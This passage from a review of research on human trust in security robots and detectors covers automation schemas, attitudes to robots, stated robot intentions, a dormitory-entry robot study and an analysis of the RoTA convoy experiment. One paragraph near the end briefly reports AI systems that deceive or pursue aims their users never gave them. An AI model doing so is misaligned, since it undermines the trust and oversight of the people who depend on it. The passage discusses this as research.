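Suppose the detector screens 1,000 harmless bags and raises 20 false alarms. The officer again starts at α = 8 and β = 2, with weights of 1 for successes and 3 for failures. If she counts the 980 bags it correctly let through as successes, her trust rises to about 0.94. If she counts only the false alarms, it falls to about 0.11. The detector's record is the same in both cases, but letting a harmless bag through doesn't seem impressive, while each false alarm means she has to do a search and deal with an annoyed passenger.

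A security officer sees nearly all of a detector's false alarms but hardly any of its misses, because a passenger with an undetected knife usually just boards the plane and the officer never finds out. She could easily end up distrusting the alarms and trusting the detector too much when it stays silent. Hiding test items in bags would help, as long as someone tells her afterwards what the detector found and missed.

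An officer's behaviour may not match her trust in the machine. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, people may continue to depend on an aid whose reliability has fallen below about 75%, even if they would do better to ignore it. Chancey, Bliss and colleagues (2017), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, propose that trust explains behaviour only if the operator has a clear choice and depending on the machine involves some risk. An officer under a standing order to search has no such choice, and her distrust might show only in how carefully she searches.

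### Perfect or useless

Some people are less forgiving of a machine's errors than others. The Perfect Automation Schema (PAS) is a set of beliefs about how well automation should work, and researchers had suggested that people who hold them lose more trust after seeing an error. *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* (Merritt, Unnerstall et al., 2015) introduced the first measure of these beliefs, a questionnaire with two subscales. These cover high expectations of automation and all-or-none thinking, the belief that automation either works perfectly or is useless.

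Trust can survive mistakes even when expectations are high. An officer can expect a detector to be right 99% of the time and still accept an occasional mistake. But if she thinks in all-or-none terms, she believes a detector either is perfect or doesn't work, so a single false alarm convinces her that it doesn't work. In the Beta model, high expectations would raise her starting trust, but this advantage would fade with experience. All-or-none thinking would increase the weight of each failure, and that weight wouldn't fade. If she gave a failure a weight of 30 instead of 3, one error would reduce her trust from 0.80 to 0.20, and it would take 120 successes to return it to 0.80.

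*Construction and validation of an updated perfect automation schema (uPAS) scale* (Gibson, Capiola and colleagues, 2023) describes the perfect automation schema as high initial expectations together with low forgiveness after a failure. Low forgiveness seems the likelier cause of brittle trust, since someone might accept that no machine is perfect and still refuse to give a particular machine a second chance.

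Rieger, Kugler and colleagues point out in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* that the evidence for the schema is mixed. Two studies used a robot simulator, and a third asked F-16 pilots about a system that stops their aircraft from hitting the ground. In these studies, people with high expectations trusted the automation more, but all-or-none thinking had no such relationship with trust. Such thinking could still make trust brittle, because a person who thinks this way might trust a machine completely until it fails and not at all afterwards. A study that measures trust only once could easily miss this change.

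Lyons, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *The Role of Individual Differences as Predictors of Trust*, studied these beliefs using an armed security robot. They recruited 316 people online and showed them a two-minute video in which the robot dealt with three actors and used a non-lethal weapon on one of them. Both PAS subscales were related to trust in the robot, as was agreeableness, a trait that includes being kind and cooperative. Each relationship held after the researchers controlled for the other traits. Agreeableness, high expectations and intellect (a trait close to curiosity) were also related to whether people wanted such robots in public and military settings.

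The participants had no history with the robot, so their answers reflect dispositional trust more than learned trust. An officer who had worked with it for a year might judge it more by what it had done than by ideas of what machines ought to be like. The robot also decided to hurt someone, which goes beyond detecting a threat. A viewer could be sure that it had picked out the right person and still not trust it to use force.

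## Trust in a machine's intentions and how it forms

A viewer who wouldn't trust an accurate robot with a weapon is worried about how it will treat people, so a better detection rate won't reassure him. He wants to know what the robot is trying to do and whose side it is on. Relationship trust can form only if a person credits the machine with intentions, or something that works like them, and then judges that they are good.

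### Seeing intentions in a machine

Anthropomorphism is the habit of attributing human characteristics, motives, emotions and intentions to things that aren't human. Humanlike looks and speech encourage it. According to *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, people are more likely to trust robots that seem very humanlike, and they trust and invest more in robots that display positive emotions. A checkpoint robot with a pleasant face and voice could therefore gain some trust before it has found any weapons.

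Apparent autonomy is a separate cue. In *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021) contrast Paro, a robotic baby seal that keeps people company, with an automated warehouse cart. People respond socially to Paro although it has no autonomy, while the cart might choose its own goals and steer around workers without seeming social. They also compare an autopilot with an autonomous drone, both of which a pilot might depend on for his life. He sets the autopilot much as he would choose a floor in a lift, but he would probably recoil from a dangerous mission in which the drone replaced his wingman. He can easily check what the autopilot is doing, but he has to believe that the drone will help him when he needs it.

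Briefly describing a robot as autonomous may do little to make it seem autonomous. In *Robocalypse?*, participants who read about a highly autonomous robot rated its autonomy 4.55 on average, compared with 4.18 for a less autonomous one. This is probably because people already have their own idea of how autonomous robots are.

People also differ in how readily they see minds in things. One questionnaire asks whether they ever wonder if their computer is running slowly on purpose because they shouted at it. *Can Robots Earn Our Trust the Same Way Humans Do?* (Christoforakos, Gallucci and colleagues, 2021) used this questionnaire in two experiments with a humanoid robot. People with higher scores were slightly more likely to find the robot humanlike in one experiment (correlation 0.21), but not clearly so in the other (0.11). Scores were almost unrelated to how trustworthy people found the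 robot. But participants only watched a video of the robot lasting about a minute, and a readiness to see minds in things might matter more with a machine that someone works beside for months.

Lyons and colleagues' review describes a survey of workers who used technology they considered intelligent. About a third of them regarded it as a teammate rather than a tool. When the workers explained what made a technology a teammate, or what would make it one, the prominent themes included its benevolence, its capacity to act on its own and how richly it communicated. An earlier theory had named these qualities, so the researchers who sorted the answers may have been inclined to find them. Still, the result suggests that at least some users find questions about a machine's goodwill meaningful.

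### Good will and principles

Once someone thinks a machine has intentions, benevolence and integrity can become reasons to trust it. Researchers often measure both by rewording questionnaires about people to refer to robots. *Facial Anthropomorphic Trustworthiness Scale for Social Robots* adapts Mayer and colleagues' three grounds for trust (ability, benevolence and integrity) in this way, but warns that they may be too narrow for social robots.

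In *Trusting Robocop* (2019), Gallimore, Lyons and colleagues asked 200 people to judge an armed guard robot after watching a two-minute video. The robot checked the badges of three men and let two through. The third looked confused and came closer to try his badge again. After a final warning, the robot drove him off with a bright strobe light. The researchers deliberately left it unclear whether the man or the robot was at fault.

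Participants rated the robot's ability, benevolence and integrity from 1 to 7. Across men and women, the averages were about 4.5 for ability, 4.1 for integrity and 2.8 for benevolence. Participants had all seen the same two minutes, and on that basis they rated the robot's ability much higher than its benevolence.

However, a low benevolence score is hard to interpret. One of the statements was that the robot is "very concerned about others' welfare". A person might disagree because they found the robot cruel, or because they think a robot can't be concerned about anything. Someone who found it cruel has a reason to distrust it, but someone who thinks robots can't have concerns may be happy to use it.

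The study's main purpose was to compare men and women. Women trusted the robot more (3.89 against 3.39) and rated both its ability and its benevolence higher, although the differences were small. Everyone saw the same video, so the difference must come from the viewers. Gallimore and colleagues suggest that women may have seen the robot as an impartial machine, or that they may have judged it by its manners, since it gave warnings before using force. The second explanation treats the robot as more of a social being than the first does, and the researchers acknowledge that the question needs more study. The robot also had a male voice, and all three visitors were men.

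Men and women didn't differ clearly on integrity. The researchers suspect that integrity takes longer to judge and needs a wider range of evidence. This seems right, because a single encounter can show that a robot warns people before it acts, but an officer would need weeks of searches to find out whether her robot treats everyone by the same rules. *Trusting Security Robotic Authority* (2026) describes such fairness as central to how the public responds to human authority.

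### When a robot states its intentions

If people care about a robot's intentions, its makers could have it state good ones. *Trusting Autonomous Security Robots* (2021) tested the effect of such statements by showing 320 people a similar video of an armed robot at a checkpoint. Each participant saw one of eight combinations, in which the robot was either reliable or unreliable and stated one of four social intentions. Because reliability and stated intention varied independently, a difference in reliability couldn't explain the effect of the stated intention.

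Reliability affected both people's trust, which the study defined as willingness to be vulnerable to the robot, and their opinion of its trustworthiness. The robot's stated intention affected only their opinion of its trustworthiness. According to the review by Lyons and colleagues, people saw a robot with a self-sacrificing intention as more benevolent and as having more integrity than robots with other intentions. A stated intention alone could therefore improve people's opinion of the robot's character, but there was no clear sign that it made them more willing to depend on the robot.

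A follow-up with 340 people, *The Role of Decision Authority and Stated Social Intent* (2022), did find an effect on trust. People trusted a security robot more when the researchers described it as benevolent than when they described it as protecting itself. The contrast may have been sharper than in the earlier study, since an armed robot that puts itself first is alarming. The researchers also varied how much authority the robot had to make its own decisions, and its intentions seemed to matter most when it could decide whether to act on them.

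At a checkpoint, a robot's intentions matter more when it has discretion. Good intentions can't change what a robot reports if it has to report every reading above a fixed limit, but if it can choose whom to stop and how roughly to treat them, its priorities affect everyone in the queue. Machines that judge people may get more discretion than machines that test for chemicals, which would give an officer a reason to ask about their intentions even if she didn't find them humanlike.

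A robot's stated intention is weak evidence, though, because anyone can program it to promise that it will put human safety first, including someone who wants it to do the opposite. Trust based on such a promise is well calibrated only if other evidence supports the promise, such as an outside inspection or a long record of keeping it.

### A robot at the dormitory door

Both experiments used questionnaires, whereas *Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people would break a security rule when a small wheeled robot asked them to. The researchers parked the robot outside locked student dormitories at Harvard, where signs told residents not to let strangers in. As someone approached, it asked in a synthesised voice, "Would you let me in?" A hidden operator controlled the robot, which carried a camera.

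In one version, the robot had no obvious purpose. In another, it appeared to be making deliveries for an invented company called Robot Grub. It carried a box of biscuits from a shop students knew, and its spoken message also mentioned the delivery.

| Version of the robot | Individuals who helped it in | Groups that helped it in |
|---|---|---|
| No stated purpose | 3 of 16 (19%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |
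| Food courier | 16 of 21 (76%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

The courier and the plain robot had the same capabilities, so the study shows that a robot's apparent purpose can change how people behave towards it. People who met the plain robot often called the situation "weird" or complained that they couldn't tell what it intended. Nobody who met the courier gave such reasons for helping or refusing. The apparent purpose made little difference to groups, most of which let the robot in either way, perhaps because their members found each other's presence reassuring.

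The disguise changed several things at once, including the robot's looks, words and cargo, so it isn't clear which mattered. A student might also have let the courier in because deliveries are normal, without considering whether the robot meant well. Human intruders can be very successful too. Booth and colleagues cite an American report from around 1999 in which undercover agents followed airport staff into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts.

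People who opened the door didn't always trust the robot. In 15 of the 72 encounters, people mentioned that it might be a bomb, and in 13 of those they helped it anyway. Booth and colleagues suggest these people may have assumed somebody else would deal with the danger. One student let the delivery robot in only to share the video. The researchers counted every successful entry as overtrust, which they defined as a belief that the robot won't deceive anyone or put them at risk. Someone who thinks a robot may be a bomb can hardly hold that belief, so some of these cases look more like reliance without trust.

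These other motives don't explain the gap between 19% and 76%, because people could have been curious, careless or eager for a good video in either version. People who rated their general trust in autonomous systems higher also tended to help more, with a correlation of 0.38. Whether they thought the robot was controlling itself made no clear difference to whether they helped, but they were more likely to talk to it if they believed someone was operating it. Of the 38 who believed this, 23 talked to it, compared with 16 of the 49 who believed it was autonomous.

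The disguise is worrying for an officer because it was so easy. A high detection rate would be harder to fake than a delivery box, so an attacker can more easily exploit trust based on a robot's apparent purpose than trust based on its tested performance.

### Competence and warmth

Psychologists often reduce first impressions to competence (perceived ability) and warmth (perceived good intentions). Warmth largely overlaps with benevolence, although some questionnaires also include sincerity in warmth. Christoforakos and colleagues tested both competence and warmth with Pepper, a humanoid robot, in online videos of a shell game, where a player hides a small object under one of three shells and shuffles them.

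In the first experiment, with 155 participants, Pepper guessed which shell hid the object. The competent version was right three times out of four, and the incompetent version was right once in four. In the second, with 157 participants, a person guessed and Pepper gave advice. The warm version gave correct advice, sympathised when the player lost and cheered when the player won. The cold version belittled and misled the player, celebrated when the player lost, and sulked when the player ignored its advice and won. Both versions appeared to know where the object was.

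Participants then reported how much faith they would have in the robot's decisions, and how well words such as "honest" and "unbiased" described it.

| Robot | Faith in its decisions (1 to 7) | Trustworthiness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.03 | 3.23 |
| Incompetent | 2.10 | 2.70 |
| Warm | 3.40 | 3.37 |
| Cold | 2.90 | 2.22 |

Competence and warmth both increased trust. Competence accounted for about 15% of the variation in people's faith in the robot's decisions and 10% of the variation in trustworthiness, while warmth accounted for about 3% and 29%. It looks as if people mainly used competence to decide whether to follow the robot and warmth to judge its character. This comparison is rough because the two experiments had different participants and different videos. Answers to a question about honesty are also bound to be affected when a robot deceives someone.

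The second experiment doesn't completely separate intention from performance. The player who followed the cold robot's advice lost, so a viewer who cared only about results would also have reason to trust the robot less. As with the hacked chemical sensor, bad intentions and bad performance can produce the same losses for the user. But viewers of the cold robot also had an explanation for the losses, because they could see that it intended the player to lose.

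The researchers also varied how humanlike Pepper was. In half of the videos, it had a name, spoke and moved its head or hands, while in the rest it had no name and displayed text on its tablet. The difference had no clear effect on trust in either experiment, but it was modest. Everyone saw the same robot body, and even the more humanlike version scored only about 2.6 out of 5 for humanlikeness.

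However, the links between trustworthiness and perceived warmth and competence varied with how humanlike participants themselves thought the robot was. The researchers' statistical models imply that each extra point of perceived warmth went with an increase in trustworthiness of about 0.34 among people who gave the robot the lowest possible rating for humanlikeness, and about 0.58 among those who gave it the highest. For each extra point of perceived competence, the increase fell from about 0.47 to 0.23. These results fit the idea that people who think of a machine as a teammate care more about its intentions.

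This is some of the most direct support for the idea, but it isn't strong. The researchers found the pattern in exploratory analyses, both results barely reached statistical significance, and neither appeared when they measured faith in the robot's decisions. People also weren't assigned their impressions at random, so something else about them might explain the pattern.

### Disliking robots in general

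Some people object to robots before they know what a particular one does or intends. The Negative Attitudes toward Robots Scale (NARS), which Nomura and colleagues developed, measures this with 14 statements that people rate from 1 to 5. According to *The Care-Dependent are Less Averse to Care Robots*, it is the most widely used validated scale of how socially acceptable people find robots. It has three subscales, for which *The persuasive power of robot touch* gives these examples:

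- **Interaction with robots (six items):** "I would feel very nervous just standing in front of a robot."
- **The social influence of robots (five items):** "I feel that in the future, society will be dominated by robots."
- **Emotions in interaction with robots (three items):** "I feel comforted being with robots that have emotions." Disagreement counts as a negative attitude.

The subscales measure dislikes that can occur separately. One officer might happily stand next to a patrol robot every day but fear what such robots will do to society, while another might accept robots as workers but find it creepy when one acts sad. The third subscale seems the most relevant to psychological analysis, but its items concern robots that have emotions, while a threat detector only has to recognise emotions in people.

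A short subscale can be imprecise. In the study of robot touch, the subscales had reliabilities of 0.71, 0.60 and 0.66. Reliability here measures how closely answers to the items in a subscale agree with each other, and researchers usually hope for at least 0.70. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents* found values between about 0.63 and 0.87 in Dutch and Japanese samples, using a slightly different measure. With scores this noisy, the relationship between the NARS and trust could be stronger than a weak correlation suggests.

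Negative attitudes may also affect whether people see a mind in a machine. In *“Cute Companion” or “Awful Thing”*, a study of robots as pets, people with higher scores on the interaction subscale thought three of the robots seemed less alive. The effects were small but fit the idea that someone who dislikes dealing with robots is slower to treat one as a partner. Seeing nothing alive in a robot could also make it unpleasant to deal with. The NARS is therefore useful alongside the PAS, which doesn't cover attitudes to robots as social beings.

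### Can anyone trust a machine's intentions?

Many philosophers would say that trusting a machine's intentions is a category mistake. Annette Baier, in her 1986 essay *Trust and Antitrust*, distinguished trusting people from merely relying on them. Kant's neighbours could rely on his daily walk to set their clocks. If he had slept in one day, they would have been disappointed but not betrayed, because he didn't walk for their benefit. For Baier, trust depends on another's good will, so a person who trusts can be betrayed as well as disappointed.

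If a trace detector misses a bomb, the officer can be angry with the maker, but it would be odd for her to feel betrayed by the detector. In *Trusting social robots*, Sweeney (2022) sets out the argument that the same is true of robots with faces and voices, because they are also objects and people should only be able to judge whether an object is reliable.

Part of this dispute is about words. "Relying" on a machine, in this philosophical sense, means depending on it because one expects it to work, which is close to performance trust. Lee and See's definition counts that attitude as trust because it doesn't require good will. A philosopher and a psychologist could agree about what the officer thinks of her trace detector and still disagree about whether to call it trust. The objection concerns relationship trust.

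The objection looks wrong as a claim about what people do. Sweeney acknowledges strong evidence that people take attitudes of trust towards social robots, and the experiments with Pepper and the guard robots suggest the same. But people can make category mistakes, so questionnaires about a robot's honesty wouldn't show that a robot can be honest, however many people answered them.

Sweeney's own answer relies on what she calls fictional dualism, the view that a social robot is an object with a fictional character attached. The character makes trust easier, but the pretence can also undermine it. She concludes that trust in a social robot, unlike trust in a person, has to rest on a separate judgement of how reliable the product is. An officer could enjoy her robot's cheerful manner, as a reader enjoys a character in a novel, and still decide from test results whether to believe its alarms.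 This is good advice about friendly voices, but it is less helpful if the officer worries that the robot might behave differently outside the test.

One reply to the objection is that the intentions are real but belong to the machine's designer, its owner or, as with the hacked sensor, an attacker. Students who wondered what the dormitory robot intended were asking a sensible question, because a hidden person was driving it.

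This reply keeps the question meaningful but gives up the idea that people trust the machine itself. It also changes what counts as evidence. If the intentions belong to the designer or owner, an officer can learn very little about them from the robot's tone of voice. She would learn more from the contract, the settings and the list of people who can change those settings.

The other reply is that some machines now pursue aims their users never gave them, as the deceptive AI systems in Matthews and colleagues' 2026 review suggest. Systems that learn by trial and error can also behave in ways even their makers find hard to explain. Lyons and colleagues describe a program playing Pac-Man that passed up nearby food to approach a hostile ghost, and another that learned to spin its spaceship as it flew. The spinning was harmless, and other players could still work with it. But knowing a designer's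 intentions isn't enough to predict behaviour the designer didn't choose.

A machine can have aims, however, without having good will. A chess program tries to win, but nobody thinks it could betray its opponent. The officer can suspect a machine if she believes only that it might pursue something that conflicts with her goals. To trust it in Baier's sense, she would have to believe that it cares about her or recognises some obligation to her, which is a much larger claim. The second reply therefore justifies distrust of a machine's aims more easily than trust in them.

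It also applies to few of the machines at a checkpoint. A trace detector doesn't pursue goals, and neither does software that only labels a face as fearful, even though its analysis is psychological. A robot that plans its own patrol and decides whom to question comes closer to pursuing goals, whether it is looking for explosives or signs of fear.

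## Tests of whether the two kinds of trust are separate

Comparing many people's ratings of trace detectors and machines that read faces can help show whether there are two kinds of trust or one, which a single officer's ratings can't do. If there is one kind, people who are unusually confident in chemical readings should also be unusually confident in readings of faces, and whatever lowers one confidence should lower the other. If there are two, many people should be high on one and low on the other, and different attitudes should predict each.

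Matthews, Lin, Panganiban and Long published the first test in 2020, in the study that introduced the RoTA. In 2022, the convoy experiment tested whether people's RoTA answers could predict their trust in a particular robot. The 2020 results fit two kinds of trust fairly well, but the 2022 results are much less clear.

### The questionnaire

The RoTA follows the format of a situational judgement test, which employers use to assess how applicants would handle a problem at work. Respondents read 20 short military and security scenarios in which a human operator works with a robot to investigate a person or event in a remote place. In ten scenarios the robot uses physics-based analysis, such as detecting traces of explosive chemicals. In the other ten it uses psychological analysis, such as detecting aggression in facial expressions or anxiety in a voice.

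After each scenario, respondents use an eight-point scale to rate how psychological the robot's judgement is, how confident they are in it and how likely they are to act on the robot's advice. Each question yields one score for the physics-based scenarios and another for the psychological ones, giving each respondent six scores. Lin and colleagues report reliabilities of 0.81 to 0.97 for these scores. These reliabilities are good, but they can't show that there are two kinds of trust, because answers to all 20 scenarios might be just as consistent.

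### Two factors

The 2020 team used factor analysis, which looks for groups of answers that rise and fall together from person to person. Suppose people who are unusually confident about the explosive traces are also unusually confident about a fingerprint match, but no more confident than anyone else about the angry face. The answers about explosives and fingerprints would then belong to one factor and the answer about the face to another. The team found two factors in the RoTA, one for each kind of scenario. The factors were correlated, so people who trusted one kind of judgement tended to trust the other.

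In their 2026 review, Matthews and colleagues take this to suggest that the two kinds of trust are distinct and that they reflect the tool and teammate models. The factors support the first claim better than the second, because they show that answers cluster within each set of scenarios but don't explain why.

The two factors may reflect how familiar the technology is rather than two kinds of trust. Most people have heard of thermal cameras and fingerprint databases, but a robot that hears anxiety in a voice may sound like science fiction. Someone wary of new technology would then give the physics-based scenarios high ratings and the psychological ones low ratings. A questionnaire about ten old gadgets and ten new ones might also produce two factors, even if none of the gadgets had anything to do with minds. To rule this out, researchers would need to include some unfamiliar physical sensors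 and some well-established psychological methods among the scenarios.

According to the HRI Scale Database, the team ran the factor analysis only on the confidence question, so it doesn't show whether people's willingness to act divides in the same way. The study also had fewer than ten respondents per scenario, or fewer than 200 in total, and factors from small samples can differ a lot in a repeat study. The team then ran a confirmatory analysis on the same people. This is a weak check, because any chance pattern in the sample that helped produce the two factors would also help confirm them.

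The database's reviewers also mark the study down for not reporting every scenario's loading, which measures how strongly answers to the scenario are related to a factor. Without the loadings, readers can't see whether some scenarios belonged partly to both factors, as one about a suspicious walk might well have.

In another result from 2020, people trusted physics-based judgements more than psychological ones, but a difference in the amount of trust doesn't require two kinds of trust.

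People with higher scores on the PAS, which measures expectations of automation, had more trust in both physics-based and psychological judgements. People with higher scores on the NARS, which measures dislike of robots, had less trust in psychological judgements, even after the researchers controlled for PAS scores. Dislike of robots therefore seemed to affect trust in psychological judgements in particular, which would be odd if the two kinds of trust differed only in amount.

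Even this can be explained more simply. Someone who finds robots creepy may also think they are very bad at understanding people. The dislike would then lower trust in the robot's psychological judgements by making it seem less competent, not by raising doubts about its intentions.

### A robot on the convoy route

People answer RoTA questions about robots they have only read about, whereas participants in the 2022 experiment worked with a robot in a simulation. The participants were 62 men and 56 women aged 18 to 40 from a university's pool of psychology students, who took part for course credit. They first filled in the RoTA, the PAS and the NARS. They also completed the Human Interaction and Trust scale (HIT), which has ten items about their intentions to trust a robot partner.

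Lin and colleagues then randomly assigned 59 people to receive the physical messages and 59 to receive the psychological ones. Each person had the same sort of robot throughout. Participants saw only the robot's text messages, not the robot.

The simulated convoy route had 24 stops. At each one, participants looked at the scene for about 20 seconds before the robot's message appeared. The scenes came in three levels of visible danger:

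- **Low:** the buildings were new, there was one suspicious object, and about one person in three looked angry.
- **Medium:** the buildings were dirty but intact, there were two suspicious objects, such as a discarded duffel bag, and one or two people looked upset and made angry gestures.
- **High:** windows were broken or boarded up, there were more suspicious objects, sometimes with fire or smoke, and the people seemed ready to fight or riot.

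Participants could look at the scene again up to three times without the message blocking their view. They then rated the threat, their own emotions and the robot's assessment on five-point scales.

The robot's verdict mostly agreed with what people could see:

| Robot's verdict | Low-danger scenes | Medium-danger scenes | High-danger scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Threatening | 1 | 4 | 7 |

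The researchers chose these numbers because a robot that contradicted the scenery half the time would soon have lost everyone's trust. This makes sense, but as a result the robot clearly contradicted the scenery only twice in the whole experiment.

The danger cues raised average threat ratings from 1.55 in the low-danger scenes to 2.61 and then 3.54 as the danger increased. The messages had a much weaker effect. On average, the physics-based group rated how psychological the robot's judgements were at 2.81 out of 5, and the psychological group rated it at 3.24. Given how widely ratings varied, a randomly chosen person from the psychological group would have given a higher rating than one from the physics-based group only about 63 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance.

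So the participants saw the two robots as more alike than the researchers did. Perhaps a robot that declares a crowd threatening seems to be judging people whatever evidence it cites. Whatever the reason, a failure to find differences between the groups is weaker evidence against two separate kinds of trust than it would be if everyone had seen one robot as measuring physical signals and the other as judging mental states.

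### Trust in the two robots was about equal

Lin and colleagues expected people to put more trust in the robot with physical evidence, as in 2020, but found no clear difference. Average confidence in the robot was 3.51 out of 5, and average willingness to act on its advice was 3.44. The type of analysis accounted for 0.3% of the variation in people's overall trust. But with 59 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference smaller than about a quarter of a point, so a slight preference for physical evidence remains possible.

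Trust depended far more on whether the robot's verdict matched the scene. For both robots, trust was about 4 out of 5 when the robot called a peaceful street safe or a riotous one threatening, and about 2.5 when its verdict didn't fit the scene. A rating of 2.5 is low but not at the bottom of the scale, so people seem to have given the robot some credit even when it contradicted what they saw.

The one exception to the equality came when the robot reported a threat in a scene with little visible danger. People then trusted it more if it cited physical evidence. But the table above contains only one such scene, in which seven people stood near a bus stop among office buildings. One group read that an X-ray camera had picked up a weapon and several unknown objects, and the other read that voice analysis had detected disorganised, agitated speech, which participants couldn't hear.

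A weapon is better evidence of danger than agitated speech, even if both sensors work perfectly. Someone who sounds agitated at a bus stop may just be wearing headphones and arguing with their mother. An officer could therefore reasonably take the X-ray more seriously without trusting physics-based analysis more in general. Lin and colleagues mention that peculiarities of the two messages may explain the result. To test this, they would need many scenes in which the physical evidence and the psychological evidence suggest danger equally strongly.

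The preference for physical evidence in 2020 did not recur, perhaps partly because RoTA respondents rate both kinds of robot one after another, which invites comparison, whereas convoy participants worked with only one. A person might rate a face reader 6 out of 8 on its own but lower that to 5 after reading about a reliable chemical sensor. RoTA respondents also have nothing to check the robot against, while convoy participants could see plenty of evidence in the street. Agreement with that evidence had such a large effect that it may have masked a milder preference.

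Checking whether the same people trusted both robots is a better test of whether the robots attracted different kinds of trust than comparing average trust. The averages could be equal even if people trusted the two robots for quite different reasons.

### Moderator effects

A moderator changes how strongly two other things are related. Height helps people more in basketball than in chess, so the game moderates the link between height and success. The convoy experiment tested whether the robot's type of analysis moderated the link between people's earlier attitudes and their trust in the robot. If psychological trust is distinct, people's confidence in psychological judgements should predict their trust in a robot that makes such judgements, but have little relation to their trust in one that doesn't.

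The RoTA score for confidence in psychological judgements correlated with trust in the robot at 0.42 in the psychological group and −0.10 in the physics-based group. Both numbers are rough because the groups were small. The usual margin of error runs from about 0.19 to 0.61 for the first and from −0.35 to 0.16 for the second, but the difference between the two correlations is too large to be easily explained by chance.

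The difference between the groups also appeared in a second measure of trust. After the last scene, participants rated the percentage of the time that the robot had shown signs of trustworthiness, such as being responsible. The same RoTA score correlated with these ratings at 0.41 in the psychological group and 0.02 in the physics-based group. People's answers about imaginary robots were therefore related to how they responded to a specific one, at least when it made psychological judgements.

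These are the correlations with trust, averaged over all 24 scenes, for the most relevant questionnaires:

| Questionnaire score | Robot citing physical evidence | Robot citing psychological evidence |
|---|---|---|
| RoTA: confidence in psychological judgements | −0.10 | 0.42 |
| RoTA: confidence in physics-based judgements | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| HIT: intention to trust a robot partner | 0.07 | 0.44 |
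| PAS: all-or-none thinking | −0.41 | −0.14 |
| NARS: interaction with robots | −0.21 | −0.38 |
| NARS: emotions in interaction with robots | 0.07 | −0.24 |

Lin and colleagues also ran a regression to estimate how well five questionnaire scores together predict trust. The scores explained about 18% of the variation, and letting their effects differ between the two robots explained a further 12%. Two of these differences were statistically significant, both for scores from the psychological half of the RoTA. One score measured confidence in the robots' judgements, and the other measured how far people thought the robots were making psychological judgements at all.

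The RoTA's psychological factor predicted trust better when the robot made psychological evaluations, so Matthews and colleagues reasonably cite the experiment in their review as validation of the measure. But the second row of the table is hard to reconcile with the idea that the two kinds of trust are neatly separate.

### The wrong score predicted trust

The half of the RoTA that measures confidence in physics-based judgements barely predicted trust in the robot with the X-ray camera and the chemical sensor (a correlation of 0.11). It predicted trust in the robot that read emotions much better (0.45), and slightly better than the psychological score did. Lin and colleagues had predicted the opposite and call the result surprising. If the two kinds of trust were neatly separate, each half of the RoTA would predict trust in its own kind of robot.

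The two confidence scores also had a correlation of 0.69 with each other, so people's confidence in one kind of judgement accounts for almost half of the variation in their confidence in the other (0.69² ≈ 0.48). Two scores that overlap this much will often predict the same things, so it is hard to tell which of them is responsible.

The regression doesn't show whether the two kinds of trust are separate. Because the RoTA scores overlapped, Lin and colleagues included only the psychological scores in the model that tested for moderator effects. The confidence effect they found could reflect psychological trust specifically, or a general confidence in security robots measured by both halves of the RoTA.

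The published correlations allow a rough calculation for the psychological group. If the two scores correlated at 0.69 within each group, the psychological score's correlation with trust would fall from 0.42 to about 0.17 among people with equal confidence in physics-based judgements. Most of the 0.42 would then reflect something the two scores share.

In the physics-based group, the results of the same calculation fit the theory better. Among people with equal confidence in psychological judgements, the physics-based score would have a correlation of about 0.25 with trust. Among people with equal physics-based scores, the psychological score would have a correlation of about −0.25 with trust. Both correlations are in the direction the theory predicts, but with only 59 people, neither is clearly different from zero.

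A single kind of trust could also explain the results. The physical messages often needed little interpretation. If an X-ray camera works at all, a weapon-shaped image is a good reason to worry, whatever someone thinks of robots. Agitated speech or a tense posture could mean many things, so people in the psychological group may have relied on their general opinion of robots to interpret them. Any questionnaire that measured this opinion would then predict trust in that group. This would explain why both halves of the RoTA and the HIT show nearly the same pattern in the table.

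Researchers could easily test whether vagueness or psychological analysis itself matters by adding vague physical messages, such as "unidentified substance present", and clear psychological ones, such as a recording in which a man boasts about his plan. If vagueness is what matters, attitudes to robots should predict trust in vague messages of both kinds. If psychological analysis itself matters, attitudes to it should still predict trust when the psychological message is clear.

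All-or-none thinking fits the vagueness explanation less well. It correlated with lower trust in the robot that cited physical evidence (−0.41), and much more weakly with lower trust in the other robot (−0.14). One sentence in the paper's results reports the stronger link for the high-expectations half of the PAS, but the paper's table and discussion report it for all-or-none thinking. The pattern is consistent with the idea that people demand perfection from a tool and are more forgiving of a teammate. But the difference between the two correlations could be due to chance, and the regression found no clear moderator effect for all-or-none thinking.

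### Signs that the scores differ

Measurement error makes the correlation between two questionnaire scores weaker than the correlation between the attitudes behind them, and researchers can correct for this. If the confidence scores had the lowest reliability that Lin and colleagues give, 0.81, the corrected correlation would be about 0.85. With the highest, 0.97, it would be about 0.71. In either case, the RoTA would be measuring two closely related attitudes rather than the same attitude twice.

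The other RoTA questions also support a distinction between the two kinds of trust. Confidence in a robot's analysis and willingness to act on its advice had a correlation of 0.81 in the physics-based scenarios and 0.87 in the psychological ones, both higher than the 0.69 between the two kinds of confidence. People therefore distinguished more sharply between physical and psychological judgements than between believing a robot and acting on what it reported. This comparison somewhat overstates how well the RoTA separates the two kinds of trust, since people answered the belief and action questions about the same scenarios, one straight after the other.

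The NARS also correlated differently with the two scores. In 2022, students who disliked the idea of emotional interactions with robots had less confidence in psychological judgements on the RoTA (−0.31), but the link with confidence in physics-based judgements was weak (−0.12). This is much like the 2020 result. The PAS results matched those from 2020 less closely. Students with high expectations of automation had more confidence in psychological judgements (0.26), but the link with confidence in physics-based judgements was weak (0.15). One might expect the reverse, since the scale is about machines working properly.

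When the students answered questions about imaginary robots, dislike of robots seemed to matter more for robots that judged minds. The pattern did not clearly appear when they worked with the convoy robot. People who disliked interacting with robots trusted both robots less, and the regression showed no moderator effect. On the trust questionnaire after the task, the subscale for this dislike was even linked slightly more strongly to lower trust in the robot that cited physical evidence (−0.35) than in the one that judged minds (−0.26).

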